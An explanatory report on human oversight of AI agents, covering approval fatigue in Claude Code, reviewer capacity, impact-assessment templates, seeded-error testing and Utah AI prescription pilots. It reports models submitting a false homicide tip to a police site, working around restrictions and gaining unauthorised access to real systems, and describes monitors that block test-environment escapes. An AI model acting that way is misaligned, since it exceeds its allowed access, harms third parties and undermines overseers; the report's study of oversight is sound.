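Suppose the benefits agency adds an agent to investigate the 600 claims that its model flags each week. For each claim, the agent reads the file, looks up local rents, emails the landlord to confirm the tenancy, asks the claimant for missing payslips, corrects the record and drafts a letter. A caseworker still signs every refusal. At about 30 actions per claim and 20 claims an hour, the agent takes about 600 actions an hour and finishes the week's claims in 30 hours.

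### Many small actions instead of one decision

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how oversight became harder as AI systems changed. Someone who checks a risk score judges a single output. A chatbot's user has to judge a long text that may have no single correct version. An agent's overseer has to follow plans, tool choices and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them.

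Agents also choose their own steps. If a landlord doesn't reply, the agency's agent might write to the letting company or search for the address online. Nobody can list every possible sequence of steps in advance, so Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before launch isn't enough and that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs.

Several agents may share the work, with one planning, another acting and a third checking the result. Failures can then arise between them, for example when one doesn't pass on information another needs. If the agent that reads the landlord's reply leaves the corrected rent out of its summary, the agent that drafts the letter will use the old figure. A caseworker who compares the letter with the summary won't notice the error, because the two match.

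Some of an agent's actions have effects before anyone reviews them. The email to the landlord reveals that the tenant has applied for housing support, which the tenant may have wanted to keep private. Even if a caseworker later makes the right decision and approves the claim, they can't take back the email.

### Which fields on the form still fit

Most templates start with the system's purpose. "Investigate flagged claims" is an accurate entry for the agent, but a regulator learns much less from it than from the same kind of entry for the model. The model could only produce a flag, so its purpose more or less determined what it could do. What the agent can do depends on which files, accounts and tools it has permission to use. The purpose field is still useful, but only next to a list of those permissions.

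The agency would enter "600 claims a week" for the agent under frequency of use in a FRIA, as it did for the model. The form would not show that the number of things that can go wrong has risen from 600 flags to 18,000 actions.

The field for the decision fits this agent worst. Canada's questionnaire offers full or partial automation, and the agency could truthfully choose "partial" because a caseworker signs every refusal, but her signature covers only one of about 30 steps. The email to the landlord can harm the claimant, and the correction to the record changes the evidence for the decision, though neither is itself a decision about the claim. If the agent has replaced the right rent with a wrong one, the caseworker will review a file that contains the error, however careful she is.

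Forms with a field for an overseer are usually designed for someone who stands apart from the work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's user typically has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. A caseworker who has told the agent to obtain a payslip wants the payslip, and each request for permission delays it. Naming an overseer also doesn't show how many agents that person is watching. Microsoft's template is more precise because a team picks one of five roles for the humans involved, but a single agent may need several of those roles. The agency might want people to approve emails before the agent sends them, watch changes to records, and have no involvement in rent look-ups.

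Other fields need little change. The agency can still list the groups of people affected, explain how to complain and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

### Five reviewers or six seconds per action

The number of full-time reviewers an agent needs is its actions per hour times the seconds per review, divided by 3,600. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour, with 30 seconds to review each, needs five reviewers. A single reviewer would have six seconds per action. Even 30 seconds is short, since a caseworker could read an email in that time but probably couldn't compare it with the claimant's file.

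If a person has to approve every action, the agent has to wait for each approval. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per action can approve 120 an hour, so the agent runs at a fifth of its speed and the week's claims take 150 hours instead of 30. A manager who bought the agent to clear a backlog will want faster approvals, and the reviewer can speed up by reading less.

Reviewing only a sample removes the wait, but a reviewer who works through the whole hour still sees just 120 of the 600 actions, so a given harmful email has an 80% chance of going out unseen. Unless the agent holds sampled actions until she has reviewed them, she sees the harmful emails in her sample only after they have been sent. Sampling is better suited to finding errors the agent repeats than to stopping a single one.

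In the third arrangement, a person watches the agent and can press a button to stop it. The weakness is delay. If a problem takes ten minutes to notice, the agent has taken 100 more actions by then. If the person needs another five minutes to decide and reach the button, it has taken 150. Three agents with the same fault would take 300 actions in the first ten minutes.

The harm from those actions depends on how many the agency can undo. At 30 actions per claim, 100 actions cover a little over three claims. Most are look-ups and notes, but about three are emails to landlords. The agency can correct the notes the next day. Halving the time it takes to notice a problem would prevent one or two of the emails, whereas blocking the agent from sending them would prevent all three.

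### What users do with permission requests

The best data on approvals come from programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. For a long time, the agent asked users by default to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

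A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe. But users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives once and shows where the work is going, while a busy programmer may face hundreds of permission requests in a day. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. They do suggest that people engage more with a few large questions than with many small ones.

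Many users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests disabled. More experienced users do so more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic report in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

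Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, so they may not be careless. They seem to move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. Part of the rise may also come from the product's settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the Anthropic report, notes that the product required manual approval by default, so users who wanted the agent to be more independent had to change the setting themselves.

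None of these figures shows whether people stop dangerous actions. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

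The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If Anthropic had kept human approval alongside the automated check, it would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%.

People may be more careful with their own code than with a practice project. The published results also omit *f*, how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands, so nobody can work out the full downside of either arrangement. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block.

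Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Manual approval caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, but manual approval would rate higher on a form with the question "Does a person approve each action?"

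### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company over 28 months, using data on 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average programmer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

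The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. Out of every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. The company later produced 310 in the same time, and about 99 of those had none, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments from people also rose, from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell from 39% to 21%. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

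Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise. If human review had been preventing many bad changes, reversals should have increased as review declined. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same problems, or perhaps human approvals had never caught many. About half of all pull requests received an approval without comment both before and after.

He and colleagues are more cautious, reading the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and noting that reversals don't capture undetected defects, outages or code that has become harder to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before reversing the change that caused it, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. The company was also a favourable place to try this. It set no limit on its programmers' use of AI tools, and software can usually be restored to an earlier version,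 whereas the benefits agency can't bring back a lost tenancy by restoring a record.

The AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after accounting for their size. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity alongside output, decide in advance which changes may go through without a person, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. An impact assessment template could ask for all three. Deciding in advance which changes can skip human review matters most, because otherwise the reviewers' workload determines which changes go unread.

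### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

The figures so far concern a shortage of time. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less its operator practises the task and the less the operator knows about what is going on. The operator then has to step in during rare emergencies, when practice and knowledge matter most.

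Mitchell and colleagues argue that with agents, this happens in several ways at once. Users approve one routine request after another and stop reading them closely. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Over months, they get less practice at the work itself, and newcomers may never learn it.

Tired users could also affect how agents behave, because developers train and evaluate agents partly on how users respond to them. If a developer counts a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. Those summaries would make the next user less careful.

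This position paper relies on other people's research and has no experiment of its own. The evidence for the short-term part is good, and Anthropic's testers closely fit the pattern, rejecting fewer dangerous commands as the requests piled up. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, since the two colonoscopy studies disagreed and some of the evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. The feedback through training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a potential loop.

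They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users can evaluate a search result when they choose, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a plan already under way. Experienced users of Claude Code do seem to have adapted, by approving less and interrupting more. But this means relying more on the stop button, with the delay that involves.

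The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need attention to use them, and that screen design can't reduce the hours people work. The third objection is that better alignment, meaning training that makes systems act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven and add that alignment based on users' ratings could reflect the users' fatigue.

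Anthropic's experiment raises a harder objection. If an automated check catches more than six times as many dangerous commands as a person does, an organisation might do better to spend its money on the check than on keeping people alert. Mitchell and colleagues allow for automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. Spotting a clearly dangerous command doesn't require it. Deciding whether to write to a particular tenant's landlord may, and the experiment doesn't show whether a person or an automated check would do that better.

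### A false police tip and an 81-day delay

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as part of an internal task at Anthropic. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who later found it in the site's records.

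Philadelphia police looked for the tip because Anthropic told them about it on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic apparently didn't know about the tip for most of that time either. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it.

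Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to Philadelphia, covers this case and others. In some, the model submitted forms it shouldn't have or worked around restrictions, sometimes on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the cases much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

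An assessment completed before this task would probably have looked harmless. "Performs example tasks on web pages" describes the purpose correctly, but nobody reading it would expect a murder inquiry. A stop button wouldn't have helped, because the harmful step was submitting a single form. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control kept the damage small. Fortune reports that in another of the cases, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Telling an agent to stop evidently doesn't protect as well as making it unable to submit.

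Keeping logs didn't guarantee that anyone would notice an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet during security tests, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

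The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as serious as the four. People could not have done this, because a single reviewer spending one minute per transcript, 30 hours a week, would have needed 98 years to get through the 9.2 million. Records on this scale can therefore only be searched automatically, even though an automated search may miss some cases.

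### Controls that don't require reading every action

After the October cases, Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Limiting permissions is the most dependable control because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The agency could let its agent read claim files and add notes but not overwrite anything. Limits also make an agent less useful, and people who notice this tend to loosen them. Nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written standing permission rules, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command.

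Making actions reversible gives people time to catch mistakes. If the system keeps every earlier version of a record, a wrong correction is a nuisance, but the original information isn't lost. If outgoing emails are held for an hour, someone who notices a fault after ten minutes can stop them before they leave the office. As with the two-day refusal letter, the delay helps only if someone checks the queue.

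The agency can then require approval only for consequential steps. If it counts just emails to landlords as consequential, a reviewer gets 20 requests an hour and has three minutes for each. If it adds corrections to records, she gets 40 and has 90 seconds for each. Each type of step it adds leaves less time per request, and if it labels every step consequential, she will soon be back to six seconds per request.

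Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and presents all its changes together. At the agency, a caseworker would see the whole claim with the agent's changes marked before anything was sent out. This would also suit the existing forms, because the agent would again produce one output per claim and wait for review. But the agent couldn't email the landlord for evidence while working on the claim, unless it submitted that email for review in a first batch.

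Automated monitoring covers the actions that no person approves in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first is important because if a monitor only sends an alert and the person takes ten minutes to respond, the agent takes its 100 further actions in the meantime.

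Monitors also raise false alarms and miss problems. If the agency's monitor wrongly stopped 2% of actions, it would send 12 false alarms an hour, and reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy a full-time employee. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check with cases designed to defeat it, and the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Ordinary work contains fewer cases like these, so the real miss rate could be quite different.

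When the check keeps blocking an agent, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. That is sensible, but the user then has to judge the most doubtful actions after a long stretch with nothing to do, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

Guidance written for agents combines these controls. The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require a person's approval. Mitchell and colleagues add measures for the people involved: breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without the agent, and reviewers who don't benefit from the actions they approve. They also propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use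 the data to judge staff performance.

### What a template would have to ask

A template for agents would need questions about permissions, speed and delay, as well as the older ones about purpose and people. The answers below are what the benefits agency might write after setting up the controls.

| Question | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| What can the agent read, change and send? | It reads claim files and rent data, adds notes, and emails claimants and landlords. It cannot overwrite records. |
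| Which of its actions can't you undo? | Emails, once they have left the queue. |
| Who approves those actions, and how long do they have? | A caseworker approves emails to landlords, at most 20 an hour. Emails to claimants follow a fixed text. |
| How many actions does it take at its busiest, and how many agents run at once? | 600 an hour, one agent. |
| What blocks an action automatically, and who gets the alert? | A monitor blocks emails to any address that isn't in the claim file and alerts the duty manager. |
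| How many actions can take effect before a person stops the agent? | About 100, if the duty manager responds in ten minutes. None would be an email to a landlord without approval. |
| Who can widen its permissions or turn approval off? | The head of operations, after updating this assessment. |
| How do you look for problems that nobody reported? | A weekly automated search of the logs, with a caseworker reading what it finds. |

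Most of these answers are easy to check against the system's settings and logs. Writing them would also have led people at Anthropic to ask useful questions in July, because the second question has no short answer when an agent can access randomly selected web pages.

Under the third answer, approving emails at 20 an hour occupies one of the agency's caseworkers for 30 hours a week. If the agent shortens the review of each claim from 25 minutes to 20, it saves 50 hours a week, or 20 after approvals. If it saves only three minutes per claim, approvals use up all the time saved. The agency should calculate the net saving before it buys the agent.

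The seventh question matters after launch. Canadian departments must update their assessment when a system's functionality changes. For most software, that means a new version and a project to install it, but an agent can gain access to another database when someone changes a setting. Unless the form requires a new assessment for that kind of change, the regulator's description of the agent will be out of date.

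## How oversight can be tested instead of described

An auditor can check most of the agency's answers about its AI agent against settings and logs, and confirm, for example, that a caseworker approves every email to a landlord. But the logs don't show whether she would stop an email that revealed something the tenant wanted to keep private. To find out, the agency has to put such an email in her queue and see what she does.

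### A checklist or a performance test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The first is a checklist that turns the Act's article on human oversight into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training or whether there is a stop button. The second is a performance test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps overseers more.

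The benefits agency could complete a checklist in an afternoon from its job descriptions, course register and product manual. Checklists are good at finding things that are missing altogether, such as an override button, without which a caseworker's skill is no use. But an agency whose four caseworkers each handle 30 flags a day could still tick every box. Adding items would help only a little, because the list has no natural end. Langer and colleagues note that it could also cover particular skills or the maximum length of an oversight shift.

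A performance test takes more work. Suppose the agency places 40 known mistakes, called seeded errors, among its real cases. If each takes an hour to prepare and 25 minutes to review, the test takes about 57 hours, or a week and a half of one employee's time. The agency also needs somebody who knows how to design the test. The result may not hold in another office, and it's unclear whether the agency should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

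A test can also miss problems with oversight. If all 40 seeded errors concern income, the test doesn't measure whether caseworkers notice misread tenancy agreements. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so it is hard to seed an "unfair" decision that everyone would recognise as wrong. A good score also doesn't show that caseworkers are free to act on the errors they notice when their manager wants more refusals.

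Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a test when the checklist results are unclear. But a badly run office can give clear answers. It would be better to decide whether to test based on the possible harm. An agency would then have to test any review meant to prevent wrongful evictions, whatever the checklist results.

They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight. It can guard against this by choosing the pass mark before the test. The benefits agency, for example, decided in advance to suspend the model if caseworkers missed more than 10 of 40 known errors.

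### A template for designing oversight

An agency has to decide who should notice what before it can test its oversight. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for that decision in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar.

The template begins with the "task layer": the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. Then comes the "oversight layer", with similar fields for the oversight task, its tools, its personnel and its organisation. The organisation completes this second layer for each kind of oversight it needs:

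- Real-time oversight stops or corrects a single output. At the benefits agency, a caseworker rejects a wrong flag.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it, for example by moving the flagging threshold.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The data protection officer investigates complaints and asks for changes.

For each kind, the organisation also describes a four-step loop in which the overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The intervention changes what they see next, and the loop starts again.

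Gaube and colleagues also distinguish what can go wrong at these steps, which would help an agency interpret a failed test. If caseworkers miss eight seeded errors, the decisive document may have been missing from the file, or they may have overlooked it or misjudged its importance. If they recognised an error but confirmed the flag anyway, they may have lacked the authority or the time to intervene.

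One of the worked examples is an AI system that scores job applicants from 0 to 100% using recorded video interviews. Its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, and even less accurate if the applicant's first language isn't English. These errors can lower the score. A hiring manager gets a warning about poor sound or transcription errors and can ignore the score. A technician watches fairness measures across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are fairness issues. Either the technician or the compliance officers can stop the system.

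The completed example assigns group comparisons to someone who sees all the applicants, which is much more useful than "a recruiter reviews every score". But it omits the suggested entries for the measurable results of oversight, the overseers' authority and how often they monitor. In the template's field for the process of assessing risk, it names the main risk instead. It acknowledges that errors may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time, but includes no figure for either.

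These omissions are allowed, since Gaube and colleagues tell users to treat the suggested entries as examples and skip those that don't apply. A deployer with too few reviewers could skip the same entries.

Regulators' forms devote far less space to oversight than this template does. Few have a field for how the oversight tools might fail or for the risks that oversight creates. But this template produces no score and has no legal force, and teams don't have to submit it to anyone. It is more useful to a team designing its oversight than to a regulator who wants proof that the oversight works.

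The template has also had little testing. Groups of its designers completed it for four examples: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that completing it for hiring revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. That is a useful finding, but the designers were unusually well placed to make it. Nobody has yet shown that a busy agency would complete the template as thoughtfully, or that its reviewers would then catch more errors.

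### What an organisation could measure

The most direct measure is the share of seeded errors that reviewers detect. The agency's caseworkers caught 32 of 40, or 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The agency suspends the model if caseworkers miss more than 10 of 40 errors. Caseworkers with a true detection rate of 80% would exceed that limit by chance in about one test in six. Since the agency tests every three months, it would have a roughly even chance of suspending the model at least once in a year when nothing had changed.

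The measure is also easy to game. A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious errors, and caseworkers who recognise a seeded claim can warn each other. Someone outside the team should choose the errors, preferably from those the model has made.

The second measure is wrongful overrides, the correct outputs that reviewers change. An agency can reduce these quickly by discouraging all overrides, but its reviewers will then miss more errors. It therefore has to report both figures and examine outputs that nobody overrode. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping.

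Review time per case is the easiest measure to collect because most systems already record it. It can show when workloads are too high for proper review, since nobody can read a benefit file in ten seconds. But a log only records how long a file was open, and the caseworker may not have been reading it for all of that time. If a manager sets a minimum of five minutes, many logged reviews will soon last just over five minutes, whether or not caseworkers are reading the files more carefully.

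Delay before intervention matters most for agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists detection delay among the useful measurements for them. An organisation can shorten the reported delay by starting the clock when an alert arrives instead of when the harm begins. Problems that nobody notices are also left out of the figure. If an agency finds nine faults in ten minutes each and a tenth after 81 days, it reports an average of ten minutes until it finds the tenth, when the average rises to about eight days. A drill gives a fairer figure, because an engineer can introduce a harmless fault without warning and time how long it takes someone to stop the agent.

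Outcomes after an override come closest to showing whether the reviewer was right, but they are also the hardest to collect. If a caseworker pays a claim against the model's advice, a later check may show whether the claimant was eligible. But if she confirms a wrong flag, the agency may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals, and many people don't.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a fuller log for companies that use AI in their own research. For each output, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, how serious they were and whether someone found them during the review or later. The benefits agency could keep the same log. A defect found after review is one the reviewer missed. The paper treats a rise in defects as a sign that oversight is falling behind, but the number also depends on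 how hard people search, so an agency that stops looking will record few defects even if its oversight is poor.

Another measure is how much human review a system needs to reach a given standard, which accuracy figures alone may not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If the same gap applied to 600 claims a week, and each review took 25 minutes, the agency would need about 24 more hours of review a week with the first system.

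### What 100 acne patients can show

Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that uses several of these measures. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after the app makes them, and then checks a weekly sample.

Published accounts of the Utah pilot differ on how physicians review the AI's prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, and that the later sample is 10% a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician and a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*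 says the second stage covers the "next approximately 500 patients", which would make about 600 in total.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the system may still make some. If it were wrong in a share *p* of cases, and the cases were independent, the chance of an error-free run would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. An error-free run therefore rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. With no errors in 500 cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

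This calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If she notices only half, an error-free record is compatible with twice the error rate:

| Cases with no error found | Physician notices every error | Notices half | Notices one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |

A company would naturally report the figure in the first column. An agency can choose the right column only if it has tested the reviewer, for example with seeded errors. The first stage of the Utah pilot would be a safe time to do this, because a physician must approve each prescription before it reaches a patient.

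Two physicians working independently can provide an estimate of the total number of errors without seeded errors. If each finds six errors and four of these are the same, each has found two-thirds of the errors the other found. This suggests that each found about two-thirds of all the errors, which would make the total nine, of which they found eight between them. The estimate is too low if both physicians tend to miss the same subtle mistakes.

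Errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. For example, the system may have trouble with photographs of darker skin. If only five of the first 100 patients have darker skin and all five get correct prescriptions, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 45%, even though the overall limit is 3%.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News. The agreement target is hard to interpret with only 100 patients. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 8% would still meet the target about 18% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% would miss it about 21% of the time.

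Agreement is also a risky target, because a physician who approved everything without looking would produce a score of 100%. The pilot would then advance to lighter supervision even though the existing supervision had failed. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the people whose agreement counts are not all independent of the company.

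Early results are available from another Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would fall short of Nolla's target, but the disagreements at least show that the physicians weren't approving every recommendation. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

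The size of the sample should depend on the possible harm. Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, and physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors in those 1,250 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.24% under the same assumptions. A third company, Legion, must reach over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

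Sampling after the early stages is better at finding frequent errors than rare ones. Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect, so they may learn of an error if the patient reports the side effect. They are less likely to hear from a patient whose cream doesn't work.

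### Green's case for evidence before adoption

Utah allows a system into use under close supervision and collects evidence while it is running. The researcher Ben Green argues that government agencies should have to produce evidence before using a system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and made two connected criticisms.

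People generally can't do what human oversight policies require of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency that would struggle to defend a model on its merits can point to the person who checks it. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewer.

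The benefits agency's first form followed this pattern, because the sentence about the caseworker lowered the risk rating but not the model's error rate.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. An agency that couldn't show that its reviewers catch errors would have to change its form of oversight or do without the algorithm.

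Reviewers who know a task well can improve on an AI system's results, so the first criticism is too broad if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. But whether reviewers help varies by task and by reviewer. This supports Green's proposal, because an agency can't assume that its own caseworkers will improve the system's results.

A more serious objection is that the best evidence comes from real use, which the proposal would delay. The agency could gather this evidence through a pilot in which people approve every output, provided it treats the pilot as a test it might fail. The existing process also makes mistakes. If caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 80 families a week, and the model with review wrongly refuses 12, waiting a year for perfect evidence would harm thousands of families. Green's standard therefore works best as a comparison with what the agency does now.

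### Cost, small agencies and realistic tests

Testing takes longer than completing a checklist, but it adds little to the time already spent on reviews. The agency's nine caseworkers spend about 3,250 hours on reviews every three months, so a 57-hour test would add less than 2%. An agency that can't spare this time for testing is putting far more time into a safeguard without knowing whether it works.

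Small agencies have a better case against seeding that many errors. A town with ten flags a week would see only 20 real cases in a two-week trial, so 40 seeded errors would outnumber the real cases two to one. If the town seeded ten errors and caught eight, its true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Several towns that use the same product could share a set of test cases and pool their results. This would show whether the product's design lets reviewers see mistakes, but the average could hide one town with overworked staff, so each town would still have to report its own caseload.

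Langer and colleagues worry that unclear requirements could discourage small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department, from using AI. A regulator could help by publishing a test procedure and supplying the test cases. It would have to change the cases regularly, because staff would otherwise learn the answers.

Realistic tests are also hard to design. Reviewers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than usual, and frequent errors may keep them alert. Seeding a few errors in everyday work avoids much of this problem. The agency should tell staff about the practice without revealing when it happens, and must make sure that no seeded error leads to a real refusal. It should also avoid ranking individual caseworkers by their scores, or they will put their effort into recognising the test cases.

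### Who checks the answers

Little is publicly known about whether anyone audits impact assessments after organisations file them. EU regulators will receive FRIAs but don't have to approve them. Outsiders can read Canada's published assessments but can't observe the departments' work, and the government's 2024 plan to verify compliance suggests that verification had been incomplete. A regulator can learn more by examining the work directly, as the UK's data protection regulator did in recruitment.

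Utah's pilots have more follow-up than most filed assessments. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share data with state-vetted outside auditors so they can check its statistics. The company is responsible for monitoring its system, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm. The state also expects a public report alongside companies' quarterly data, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

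Much of this evidence still comes from the companies. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that, about three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had received two monthly reports and considered them in substantial compliance. A regulator can confirm from such a report that the company sent the required figures, but must re-examine cases to know whether the physicians were right.

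At the benefits agency, an auditor could likewise draw 100 refusals that caseworkers had confirmed and have an experienced official reassess them without seeing the model's flag. At 25 minutes each, this would take about 42 hours. If 60 of the 600 weekly flags are wrong and caseworkers catch 80% of those, the official should find about two wrong refusals in the sample, compared with about ten if caseworkers catch none.
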